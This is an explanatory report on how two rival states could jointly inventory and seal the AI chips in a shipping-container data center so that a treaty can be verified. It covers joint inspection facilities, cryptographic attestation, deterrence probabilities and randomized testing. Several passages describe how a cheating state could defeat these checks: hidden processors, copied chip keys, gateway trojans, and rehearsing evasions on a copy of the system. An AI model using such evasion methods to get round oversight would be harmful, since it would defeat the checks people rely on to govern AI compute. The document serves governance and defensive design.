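# Verifying what hardware is inside a sealed AI compute enclosure

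## The sealed container proposal and why it needs an inventory

A sealed AI compute enclosure is a closed physical boundary around the computers that train or run artificial intelligence. The owner keeps control of the machines and keeps their work private. Another party, usually a rival government in the proposals, uses automatic reports from inside to check that the owner is keeping to an agreement. An enclosure can surround a single chip, a cabinet of chips or a whole building, and in one proposal it is a shipping container that the owner may take to a secret location. Reports from such a container are useful only if both sides know what is in it, so they would first have to agree on a hardware inventory that records every component, its identity and its connections. There is no public record of two governments doing this for AI hardware.

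### Why agreements about AI lead to checks on chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, studies how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. The container is one of its ideas. The paper calls the party that wants to show its compliance the Prover and the party that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under a treaty that binds both sides alike, each state plays both roles.

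Countries could verify the naval treaties of the early twentieth century and some Cold War nuclear agreements without much help from the other side, using spies, later satellites, and other unilateral means. AI is harder to monitor from outside. A satellite image shows the rough scale of a data center, and other sources may suggest which machines are in it, but the same machines can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and their use can change from week to week.

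The Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation, and the two must decide what to examine. Developers make AI from data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are information, so a Prover can hand over or delete one copy and still hold another. AI chips are processors specialised for AI work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill data centers. Each chip is in only one place at a time, and people can count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that very few companies can make such chips, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Because the supply is finite, every chip the Prover accounts for leaves fewer available for hidden activity, although the count would miss chips from a secret factory.

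A treaty with inspections of this sort is still a distant prospect. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account doesn't mention hardware inspections, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

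### What a military Prover cannot show

An inspector who visits a base to look at nuclear weapons also learns something about how the base works and where it is weak. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes the Prover less secure, or the Prover believes it does. That belief can be enough to stop an inspection. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he worried that foreign powers would learn about his security apparatus and use the knowledge against his regime.

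The tradeoff is worse for some checks than for others. The Prover may lose nothing if a check reveals only the fact at issue, or if the Verifier's spies already know everything it would reveal.

Chip locations are especially sensitive. One way to monitor chips is to record where each one belongs and then visit to check that it is there. The Verifier can also check remotely by sending a chip a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from a chip no more than about 150 kilometres away. A company might accept either method, but a military that regards its chips as part of its fighting strength probably would not, because an enemy could use a list of their addresses to choose targets. Even in peacetime, the list would help an adversary plan a cyberattack.

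Harack and colleagues choose assumptions that make the problem hard, and two of them are reasons not to exempt secret machines from a treaty. The first is that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work that a treaty may need to cover. The second is that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so small installations matter as well as giant ones. Under these assumptions, a fleet of exempt containers would be a good place to break the rules.

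### The container, step by step

The containerized data center is meant to let the Verifier learn in detail what hardware it holds without learning where it is. It consists of one or more pods inside a standard shipping container. A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together on one task. The design uses shipping containers because they are common and move by ordinary transport, which is also why some armed forces hide weapons in them. A larger unit might depend on rare infrastructure that could reveal its location.

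Before the container goes anywhere, engineers from both sides examine it together in a hardware verification facility, a site both sides have secured. They establish an agreed inventory of exactly what hardware is inside and how it is configured: the wiring, the open ports, and the firmware and settings on each device.

The parties then close the container, and its shell, or a layer within the shell, becomes the security boundary. That boundary has to be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who opens or alters it leaves a sign that the Verifier can detect. A fragile seal that nobody can replace unnoticed is more useful to the Verifier than a heavy lock that an expert can pick without a trace.

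Next, the parties switch on the data streams. Some carry evidence about the computation, and others carry readings from sensors that detect tampering with the hardware. The Verifier will receive both remotely, over a network that the Prover controls, so the messages need cryptographic protection against forgery.

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If a device in the container sends the Verifier the hash of each day's records, the Prover has committed to those records without showing them, and cannot swap in doctored ones later. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how the two sides could use such commitments. The Prover would bring the original data to a neutral data center under joint oversight, where software would confirm that the data match the earlier commitments. The Verifier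 would learn only whether the computations followed the rules.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows the Verifier which key signed the report and, if that key has never left its device, which device sent it. A root of trust is a secret key held in the hardware itself, and the device's other proofs of identity depend on it. A chip with a root of trust can perform remote attestation, which means it signs a statement about its own identity and the code it is running.

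Harack and colleagues propose separate roots of trust for the enclosure as a whole and for the chips, pods, network switches and monitoring devices inside it. They reason that a state with enough time might steal one key but would find it much harder to break several parallel systems without setting off an alarm.

Then the Prover takes the container away. All its traffic passes through network equipment that the Prover runs, which hides the route. The Prover can cut the connection, but the Verifier would notice, and the agreement could require the Prover to return any container for reinspection if it is disconnected for more than a set number of seconds. The Verifier knows only the chips' relative location, meaning which enclosure they are in, but not where that enclosure is.

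### What the engineers would find inside

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack in which 72 GPUs work as one unit. Harack and colleagues say it may lead AI developers to organise their work around pods of that size, and a container could plausibly hold at least one.

The GPUs sit on compute trays, flat metal drawers that also hold general-purpose processors, memory, network adapters and a small management computer with its own firmware. Separate trays hold the switches that pass data between GPUs, and a bundle of copper cables at the back of the rack connects the two kinds of tray. Power units convert the incoming supply and feed it to the trays. Liquid coolant flows in through one set of pipes and carries heat out through another. A container around the rack would need its own power distribution, pumps, heat exchangers and a link to the outside world, plus any sensors the Verifier had asked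 for.

Counting the GPUs in a rack is easier than checking how they are connected. If the switches let each of the 72 GPUs exchange data with every other, 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs can communicate. Whether a particular pair can communicate, and how fast, depends on cables and switch settings that nobody can determine by looking at the front of the cabinet. An agreement that limits how many chips may work on one task limits those connections, which could differ between two racks with identical parts lists.

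The engineers also have to check the parts that do no computing. Harack and colleagues advise both sides to treat any hardware near computing or networking equipment as a possible means of attack. For example, someone who measures a GPU's power draw a thousand times a second can, under certain conditions, extract data from it, even if the chip uses confidential computing, which shields data from outsiders while the chip processes it. A recorder hidden in a power supply could therefore expose the Prover's secrets. The Verifier also has to worry about processors hidden in parts such as pump housings, since it couldn't be confident in its other checks if one might be there.

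### Why every later report rests on the first examination

Once the container has gone, the Verifier has only messages from devices it can no longer see. Suppose an agreement lets containers run finished models but not train new ones, and a gateway sends the Verifier a hash of everything that passes in or out of the rack. Every hash could be genuine while a second set of processors, connected to the same power supply but not to the gateway, trained a model. Or suppose the Prover had copied a chip's secret key before the joint examination. Another machine elsewhere could then sign reports of compliance that appeared to come from that chip. In both cases, the cryptography would work as designed, but the Verifier would reach the wrong conclusion because it had been mistaken about the hardware from the start.

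The study's other proposals also depend on checking the hardware first. Harack and colleagues write that remote attestation and confidential computing can verify software once the parties have shown that the hardware beneath it is compliant. They also describe several ways to control the data that crosses an enclosure's boundary, from complete disconnection to mandatory encryption with keys from both sides. All of these rely on an earlier, extensive check that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate.

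Additional data streams would help the Verifier by adding components that a cheating Prover must corrupt before the container is sealed, but each of those components also needs examining. A power meter, for example, might expose the second set of processors, since the container would draw more electricity than its declared chips could use. But the meter is also part of the container, so a Prover that could slip in unlisted processors might also have altered the meter. Only the joint examination can rule that out.

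Problems can also start before the parts reach the facility. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that supply chains and data centers would need better security to stop anyone from smuggling or manipulating chips before they enter a secure enclosure, and that several parties would have to audit the hardware and software for backdoors. A backdoor built in at the factory would be present in every chip the engineers unpacked, so comparing the chips with one another would not reveal it.

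Mistakes in the inventory are easier to correct at an ordinary data center, where inspectors can return at random, on suspicion, or whenever the Prover replaces a part. They cannot make unannounced visits to a container whose location they do not know. The Verifier can ask the Prover to bring it in, but the request gives the Prover warning, and the journey gives it time to remove or hide evidence. The seal and sensors are supposed to reveal such tampering, but an intact seal would not reveal anything the original inventory missed.

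### How speculative the proposal is

Harack and colleagues are fairly confident that a Prover can show what equipment an ordinary fixed data center contains, and that it contains nothing else. They think the Prover has "ample tools" for this, many of them familiar from nuclear arms control. They consider the sealed container worth exploring, but say it "should be regarded as highly speculative until further work has been done."

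Some of the doubt is technical. Sensor readings might reveal the container's position, and each repair might require a trip back to the facility. The security of the keys is also in doubt. Harack considers commercial confidential computing adequate for work of low or medium sensitivity, but its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. Experts disagree widely about hardware-based verification between states in general. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to impossibility.

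The remaining doubt is political, because armed forces might refuse to commit to a byte-by-byte record of their computing, even if only privacy-preserving software in another facility would ever read it. Less specific data could still reassure the other side. For that situation, Harack and colleagues outline a narrower agreement in which containers would only run finished models (inference), while the major work of developing new models took place in large data centers at known locations. This would suit two states that expect power to shift between them mainly through the development of new models. If one of them began to leave the agreement, its development sites would be exposed to attack, but some of its hidden containers would probably survive, which would reduce the temptation to strike first.

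Under that bargain, the requirements for the data streams would be looser, but those for the inventory would be nearly as strict. Most AI chips that can run a model can also help train one, so the Verifier would depend on knowing what hardware is inside each container to confirm that the container was doing only the permitted kind of work.

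## What the inventory must prove to each side

Harack and colleagues write that a Prover would have to demonstrate that "particular hardware (and no other hardware)" is present and arranged in particular ways. That statement can be false in several ways, and evidence that rules out one may not rule out another. For example, photographs of every circuit board would help to show that the declared parts are present, but not which firmware they run. The statement is easier to check as five claims, about identity, completeness, configuration, integrity and time.

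### The five claims

Identity means that each part is the model the Prover declared. Counting parts can't establish this. Nvidia's *Hardware* page for the GB200 rack lists 72 GPUs, nine switch trays, two management switches and eight power shelves. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* gives the same numbers for the GB300 rack, which holds a newer GPU. A Prover could therefore declare the older rack, install the newer one, and pass a count while having more capable chips than the agreement allowed.

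The engineers also need to tell apart chips of the same model. Otherwise, if they reopened the container for a repair, they could not know whether it still held the chips they had examined. A secret key inside each chip could identify it, if both sides trusted the key to stay secret. For identifiers that the engineers only need to check in person, Harack and colleagues suggest something as simple as glitter in adhesive. The glitter forms a random pattern that the engineers can photograph.

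Completeness means that nothing undeclared is inside the enclosure. If the inventory is incomplete, hidden processors could train a forbidden model, or a hidden transmitter could send data out, without leaving a trace at the gateway.

Configuration covers the wiring, the open ports, the firmware and any radios. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange results constantly, so slow links slow the training. A Prover that declared slow links but kept a fast port it could reopen might connect several "inference" containers into one training system.

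Integrity means that nobody has altered the parts. A gateway could be the declared model, in the right place and with the right cables, and still contain a hardware trojan, which is a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board. The gateway might then leave some traffic out of the hashes it sends to the Verifier. Engineers have no known way to examine an advanced chip completely without destroying it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any processor it did not make domestically, even after an inspection.

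The last claim is that all the others were true at the moment of sealing. Suppose the engineers need four days to examine the rack's 18 compute trays. The Prover could present a tray that passed on Monday again on Thursday, in place of one it had altered, or load different firmware after the engineers had read the approved version. The parties would therefore have to watch the hardware continuously from the first check until the container closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar monitoring for ordinary data centers, with security cameras pointed at the chips to ensure that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

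### What the Prover needs from the inspection

Cankaya assumes the worst case for both sides. For the Prover, this means the Verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal the Prover's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Prover can protect these during the examination by bringing machines with no data on them, but the inspectors could leave something behind that steals the data later.

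The Prover's first requirement is that the inspectors plant nothing. They could hide a recorder, and a test instrument meant to read a device's firmware might also be able to change it, so the Prover has to examine the Verifier's tools as well as watch its people. The inspectors might also be working for someone else, and Cankaya suggests that the Prover could require a team from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

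Inspectors must also leave without any secret keys. With a copy of a chip's key, the Verifier could forge reports that made an honest Prover look guilty, and it might be able to read data that others had encrypted for that chip.

Design secrets are harder to protect, because the purpose of the visit is to examine the hardware closely. Harack and colleagues expect leading chip designers and manufacturers to resist joint checks of how they make their chips, since those checks could reveal the trade secrets that keep them ahead. Their governments would regard the loss as a major economic risk, and perhaps a military one. A company could object to detailed images of a finished chip for the same reason, and that company might not be a party to the agreement.

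Finally, nothing in the container may help the Verifier find it. That rules out an undeclared satellite-navigation receiver, but ordinary tamper sensors can also reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues describe how a Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and check when it appeared in a container's readings. A few such events in different places would be enough to locate the container. Seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 5 kilometres per second, so a reading accurate to a hundredth of a second would fix the distance from the source to within about 50 metres. Readings accurate only to the nearest minute would leave an uncertainty of about 300 kilometres.

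The Prover could shield the container, choose less precise sensors, or give the readings only to software it had inspected. Each measure would also make the sensors less useful to the Verifier. The two sides would have to agree on the precision of every sensor and clock and record it in the inventory, along with the model number.

### Why absence is hardest to prove

The Prover can show that a GPU is present by pointing to it, but to show that there is no hidden radio, the engineers have to look everywhere a radio could be. Harack and colleagues compare this search to proof by exhaustion in logic, which establishes a claim by checking every possible case. They note that verification usually starts from declarations, because a list of declared objects is finite and anyone can check it. Inspectors then have to look for omissions separately.

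Small components are easier to hide, so they make the search longer. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Prover that wants to show that a data center's only outside connections are the monitored ones. Checking the main network cables is only the first step. The Prover must also show that no other hardware in the building can send a signal out, and that nobody can bring in a transmitter later, perhaps on a small drone.

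Engineers can start with an empty container and examine each part before it goes in, so they don't have to find a hidden object among hundreds of others. But they face the same problem inside each part. A power supply, for example, contains circuit boards covered in small components, and one of those could be a recorder. The parties could list the power supply as a single item and treat an extra chip inside it as an alteration, or they could list every chip and treat the extra one as undeclared. Either way, someone has to open the power supply or inspect its interior through the case.

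Measuring totals, such as power consumption, can replace some of the searching. Nvidia gives the GB200 rack's power consumption as about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. One extra GPU would therefore raise the total by about 1.4 percent, which a good meter might detect if the engineers knew exactly how much power the declared hardware should draw. A transmitter using a tenth of a watt would add less than one part in a million. Power measurements can therefore help rule out a large amount of hidden computing, but not a small radio.

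Even a perfect search of the container would not show whether the Prover had more chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats that as a separate problem from checking a state's declared facilities. It proposes looking for hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips in other ways, including whistleblower programs and intelligence work.

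### How the threat sets the depth of the search

Baker and colleagues concentrate on violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips would fill about 28 racks of 72 GPUs, so one undeclared GPU in one container would hardly matter to a treaty about projects of that size. A Prover cheating on that scale would have to alter or hide chips in many containers, so engineers who checked only a random selection of containers would have many chances to catch it.

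Harack and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a single modified component to get inside a pod's trust boundary, the line around the parts that must work as claimed. That attacker might gain access to large amounts of unencrypted data. The researchers conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against this, because the one modified chip may be among those the engineers did not test.

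Such a leak would normally harm the Prover, so for this threat the Prover has more reason than the Verifier to want a deep examination. The Verifier has a similar problem with the few devices that produce its evidence. If all the container's traffic passes through one gateway, altering that gateway could be enough to falsify every report about the traffic. It would make sense to inspect only a sample of the GPUs but examine the gateway down to its smallest components. Some designs go further and leave the advanced chips outside the trust boundary.

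### The covert adversary

No examination can guarantee that it will find everything. Defending a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz told Senate hearings in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) takes a similar view of AI chips. It argues that the right standard against a state is the kind of assurance international nuclear inspectors provide, where tampering leaves evidence, rather than tamper-proof hardware. The parties still have to decide how much assurance is enough.

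Cryptographers faced a version of this question when they designed ways for people who distrust each other to compute something together. Some methods protected only against participants who follow the rules but try to learn extra information from the messages. Others protected against participants who might break the rules in any way, but these methods were often too slow to use. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a model in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, for which the embarrassment would be too damaging.

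In their model, the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In their basic method, one participant prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it, then uses the remaining copy. If one copy is rigged, the check has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, so the deterrence factor is 50 percent. With ten copies, it rises to 90 percent.

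Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor is the chance of detection if someone cheats. It is conditional on cheating because, as they explain, a participant who cheats only once in a hundred times can't be caught more often than that, however good the check is. For the inventory, the factor is the chance of finding a hidden processor when there is one. A long record of clean inspections doesn't reveal that chance, because the Provers may have been honest or the engineers may have missed hidden processors.

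The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper about false reports in supply chains, gives a formula. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *g* the gain from cheating and *S* the penalty. If the cheater loses the gain when caught, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*, and cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *S*). If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, the expected value is *g* − *pS*, and *p* has to be greater than *g*/*S*.

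Suppose that cheating is worth 10 units to the Prover. The required probability of detection would then be:

| Penalty | If detection removes the gain | If the Prover keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | More than 10% | More than 11% |
| 30 | More than 25% | More than 33% |
| 12 | More than 45% | More than 83% |
| 8 | More than 56% | No probability is enough |

If the penalty is small, deterrence depends heavily on whether the Prover keeps what it gained by cheating. The Prover gains nothing from a hidden processor if the engineers find it before the container leaves, but if the Verifier finds it a year later, the Prover may already have trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere. A joint examination this early can therefore deter cheating with a lower chance of detection than a later check would need.

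Deterrence may still leave the Verifier with more risk than it can accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back their AI development, each of which might secretly advance. In one of its cases, a 32 percent chance of detection within a year is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. In the same model, reducing its chance of success to 5 percent would require about eight times as many findings per month. The paper also sets an upper limit on verification, because a country may refuse to join if the checks burden it too much. The Prover's worries about keys and location are part of that burden.

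The formulas assume that the Prover cares about the average result, makes the choice once and knows the chance of detection. A state could try to lower that chance by practising. Cankaya warns that an attacker can test its methods in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only the ones that work reliably. A Prover could hide a processor in an identical rack and ask its own engineers to find it. An examination that caught 90 percent of careless attempts might do much worse against a method those engineers had failed to detect.

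Cankaya proposes using several kinds of check, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. If three independent checks each had a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden processor, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. The benefit would be smaller if all three shared a weakness. The checks would not deter a government that had already decided to leave the agreement and did not fear the penalty.

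### A sample record for one rack

The table below illustrates an inventory record for one GB200 rack in a container that may run finished models but not train new ones. Most of the counts are Nvidia's per-tray figures multiplied by the number of trays. The totals for the two kinds of network adapter match those Nvidia publishes for the whole rack. The counts of cable cartridges, USB ports and display ports come from the server maker Gigabyte's datasheet for its own version of the rack. The gateway is an addition to the standard rack. The identifiers, permitted connections and tolerances are invented.

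| Component | Count | Identifier | Permitted connections | Main claim it supports | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 72 | Serial number and public key | Processors on its tray; the rack's GPU switches | Identity | No extras or substitutes; a dead GPU stays in place, listed as off |
| General-purpose processor | 36 | Serial number | Devices on its own tray | Identity | No extras or substitutes |
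| GPU switch chip | 18, in 9 trays | Serial number and firmware hash | GPUs in this rack | Configuration | No unlisted link |
| GPU cable cartridge | 4 | Photographs and glitter pattern | Compute trays to switch trays | Configuration | A broken link is acceptable, an extra one is not |
| Cluster network adapter | 72 | Serial number | None | Configuration | Every port physically blocked |
| Storage and management network adapter | 36 | Serial number and firmware hash | Gateway; management switches | Configuration | No other cable |
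| Storage drive | 90 | Serial number and capacity | Its own tray | Completeness | Only agreed software at sealing |
| Management controller | At least 63 | Location and firmware hash | Management switches | Integrity | Exact firmware match |
| Management switch | 2 | Serial number and firmware hash | Management controllers; gateway | Configuration | No other open port |
| USB and display ports | 18 of each | Tray and position | None | Configuration | Every port physically blocked |
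| Power supply unit | 48, in 8 shelves | Serial number and X-ray image | Rack power bar | Completeness | Rack power within 2% of the agreed figure |
| Fans, pipes and housings | Every item | Photograph or X-ray image | Power and speed control only | Completeness | No part that can compute, store or transmit data |
| Gateway | 1 | Serial number, public key and firmware hash | Listed adapters and switches; one outside line | Integrity | No unexplained component |
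| Closed container | 1 | Seal images and a time signed by both sides | One outside line; power and cooling | Time | No gap in joint observation before closing |

The 72 cluster network adapters show why the permitted connections need their own column. They are standard equipment, but each can carry 400 gigabits per second, and the rack's total of 28.8 terabits per second would be very useful for joining it to other racks for training. Harack and colleagues cite calculations suggesting that inference needs very little outside bandwidth, so an inference container could probably do without these ports. Blocking them physically is safer than switching them off in software, because the Prover might be able to switch them back on remotely.

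The engineers would also need the specifications of the exact version they are inspecting. Nvidia lists four data drives in each compute tray, while Gigabyte's tray has eight bays for such drives. If a Prover filled only four bays in each Gigabyte tray, the rack would have 72 empty bays, and the engineers would have to check and block each one.

A tolerance can also leave room for cheating. Two percent of 120 kilowatts is 2.4 kilowatts, which is more than one GPU and its share of the supporting equipment would use. With that tolerance, the power measurement could not rule out a single hidden GPU, so the engineers would have to rely on examining the parts.

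Tolerances are necessary because an honest Prover's hardware can also produce mismatches. Aumann and Lindell's model guarantees that nobody accuses an honest participant, but Cankaya points out that real evidence comes with no such guarantee. A failed hash might mean that the Prover cheated, or that a cosmic ray changed one bit in a memory chip. The sample record lists more than 400 individual parts. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing a check by accident, an honest Prover would have about four unexplained failures per rack, and a 98 percent chance of at least one. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and to agree on a procedure that escalates until they can attribute a mismatch to error or malice.

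Before sealing, the easiest response to a doubtful part is to replace it. But if the Prover could always call the part defective and offer another, it could keep trying to slip in altered parts, and the penalty in the deterrence formula would be close to zero. To prevent this, the parties could keep every rejected part for joint study and agree in advance how many unexplained failures would stop the examination.

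## How two distrustful parties can examine the same hardware

Suppose the Verifier's engineers take a compute tray to their own laboratory, test it for a week and find nothing wrong. The Prover then wants a week alone with the tray to check that the Verifier has not hidden a recorder in it. When the tray comes back, the Verifier no longer knows whether it is the one its engineers tested. The Verifier could ask for another week, but then the Prover would have the same doubt as before.

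Harack and colleagues conclude that no fixed order of private tests solves this problem, because whichever side has the hardware last can alter it after the other side's final test. Thorough tests make the suspicion worse because they may need complex equipment, which a side testing in private could also use to alter the hardware.

Nuclear arms control has the same difficulty with measuring instruments. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) notes that the host and the inspectors typically both want final access to an instrument. Traditionally, the side that built the instrument got final access, and the other side got only an earlier or more limited check.

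Buying the equipment from a commercial supplier doesn't make it trustworthy to both parties. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* defines the supplier as the last party to have had sole control of the equipment. If an Nvidia rack has spent a month in the Prover's warehouse, the Prover counts as its supplier.

### The hardware verification facility

Harack and colleagues propose that neither side examine the hardware in private. In the hardware verification facility, engineers from both sides work at the same time, under strict limits on the people, objects and data that may enter or leave. Either the Verifier or the Prover can run a demanding test while the other's engineers watch. The two sides could also use the facility for other objects they both need to trust, such as devices that monitor network traffic.

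This only works if each side watches the other closely. An engineer who can swap a chip while a colleague from the other side looks away, even for five seconds, has had unsupervised access to the hardware. Johnston and Warner (2010), who tested security devices for weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory, give some reason for caution in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They thought the two-person rule, under which nobody carries out a crucial nuclear task alone, was probably prudent. But they found that most organisations, including the US Department of Energy, did not define it very specifically and often applied it inconsistently, and that hardly anyone had studied it outside missile silos.

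Johnston and Warner also listed 25 warning signs that a security measure is mostly for show. They judged that 6 typically applied to nuclear two-person rules and 16 to tamper-indicating seals. Joint watching therefore looks like one of the sounder parts of an inspection, provided the parties agree in writing on how close the watcher stands, whether a camera can replace a person, and what happens to an open tray when someone needs a break.

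### A testing phase that could end at any time

In a footnote, Harack and colleagues mention a way to keep private tests when the parties' main worry is that the last one to hold the hardware will modify it. A random number generator driven by radioactive decay would set the order of the tests, and the testing phase would have no fixed length. A party that tampered with the hardware could not be sure its turn was the last.

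They give no numbers, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose the two sides take turns, every test detects any tampering, and after each turn the testing stops with probability *p*. A party that tampers on its turn escapes only if the testing stops immediately afterwards, which happens with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.05, the chance of escape is 5 percent and the testing lasts 20 turns on average. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would raise the average to 100 turns.

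Real tests miss things. Let *d* be the probability that a test detects the tampering, and *E* the chance that the tampering escapes, counted from the end of the turn in which it happened. The testing may stop at once. If it continues, the other side tests the hardware and misses the change with probability 1 − *d*. The testing may then stop, or the cheater may get the hardware back, leave it alone and be in the same position as before. This gives

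*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*E*].

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9, *E* is about 6 percent, only slightly worse than with perfect tests. This holds only if each test has an independent chance of finding the change. If the tests always miss the same tenth of possible alterations, repeating them doesn't help with those, and the chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent, for a cheater that picks its alteration at random. A cheater that had practised on a copy could choose an alteration that the tests never find, and would escape every time.

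If the parties agreed on a maximum of 40 turns, whoever had turn 40 could tamper safely. A constant stopping probability avoids this but makes the length of testing unpredictable. At *p* = 0.05, about one phase in 20 would last more than 60 turns. Tossing a coin to decide who tests next could give one side several turns in a row, which would raise the chance of tampering going undetected from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent, even with perfect tests.

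Neither side can be allowed to predict or control the draw. After every turn, once the hardware is back in a shared store, each side could write down a secret number from 1 to 20. They then reveal the numbers together, and testing stops if the sum is divisible by 20. As long as one side chooses its number at random, the chance of stopping is exactly one in 20, however the other side chooses.

Harack and colleagues add that the tests must be fast and cheap. If examining a rack took four days, 20 turns would take 80 days. Private turns also expose the Prover's secrets, because a Verifier could copy a secret key without leaving any alteration to find. The method might suit a simple power meter that holds no secrets, but it would be a poor way to examine a rack of GPUs.

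### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues designed their solution for instruments that measure nuclear weapons and show inspectors only a limited result. The inspectors need to authenticate the instrument, which means gaining confidence that its results are correct, while the host needs to certify it, which means making sure it reveals no secrets.

The two sides develop the instrument together. The host then certifies several copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares and test the chosen instrument together before using it. The host has already checked whichever copy the inspectors use, and it cannot know in advance which copy they will take apart.

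Dismantling randomly chosen copies can work well for a small, critical part. Suppose the Prover delivers ten copies of the container's gateway, one of them altered. If a fair draw selects one for use and the Verifier dismantles the other nine, it finds the altered copy nine times in ten, assuming that dismantling always reveals the change. One time in ten, the altered copy ends up in the container. If the Verifier dismantles only one and the other eight become spares, it finds the altered copy one time in ten, and that copy most likely ends up among the spares.

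*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos, explains that random selection moves the detailed examination to a better time and place, but makes it harder for inspectors to know that neither the copy in use nor the copy in their laboratory has changed since the selection. The paper recommends building equipment from modules, so that inspectors can take one away without taking the whole system, but warns that very small modules are easier to lose track of. In an AI rack, a compute tray or power shelf would probably be a more practical unit than a single chip.

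GPUs fit the method badly. MacArthur and colleagues say that neither side should accept a "black box", meaning any part of the design it does not fully understand, and their slides add that there should be no secret keys. A GPU is a black box to at least one side, and its root of trust is a secret key. Harack and colleagues also say there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so a clean GPU in the laboratory does not establish that the one in the rack is clean. Copies therefore make most sense for the gateway, sensors and test instruments, which the two sides could design together and keep simple.

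MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, but a Verifier has to plan for the case where one is not.

### Nine steps from declaration to seal

Harack and colleagues describe the facility only briefly and do not give a full procedure. The procedure below combines their proposal with practices from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how nuclear inspectors check what states declare, and Brotz and the Los Alamos papers cover the equipment. The remaining steps and most of the details are inferences from the problems the procedure has to solve.

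| Step | Who acts | Who watches or checks | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Prover | Verifier | Baker, on nuclear treaties |
| Committed parts list | Prover | Verifier, which keeps a hash of the list | Inferred |
| Delivery | Prover | Both, at the door | Inferred from the rule on sole control in Brotz |
| Random selection | Both, in a joint draw | Both | MacArthur and colleagues, on nuclear instruments; joint draw inferred |
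| Examination | Both teams | Each watches the other | Harack and colleagues |
| Supervised assembly | Prover's technicians | Verifier's engineers | Brotz, on treaty equipment; roles inferred |
| Powered test | Prover runs it; Verifier picks the inputs | Both | MacArthur and colleagues, on nuclear instruments; roles inferred |
| Signed record | Both | Both | Inferred |
| Sealing | Both | Both | Harack and colleagues; details inferred |

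Before any hardware arrives, the declaration lists the container's hardware models, counts, permitted connections and tolerances. The Prover could leave something out and hope that the engineers will look only for what is on the list. Baker reports the same weakness in an early nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The engineers should therefore treat any unlisted object as a discrepancy. The Verifier could also demand more and more detail to learn design secrets, so the parties would agree beforehand what facts a declaration must contain.

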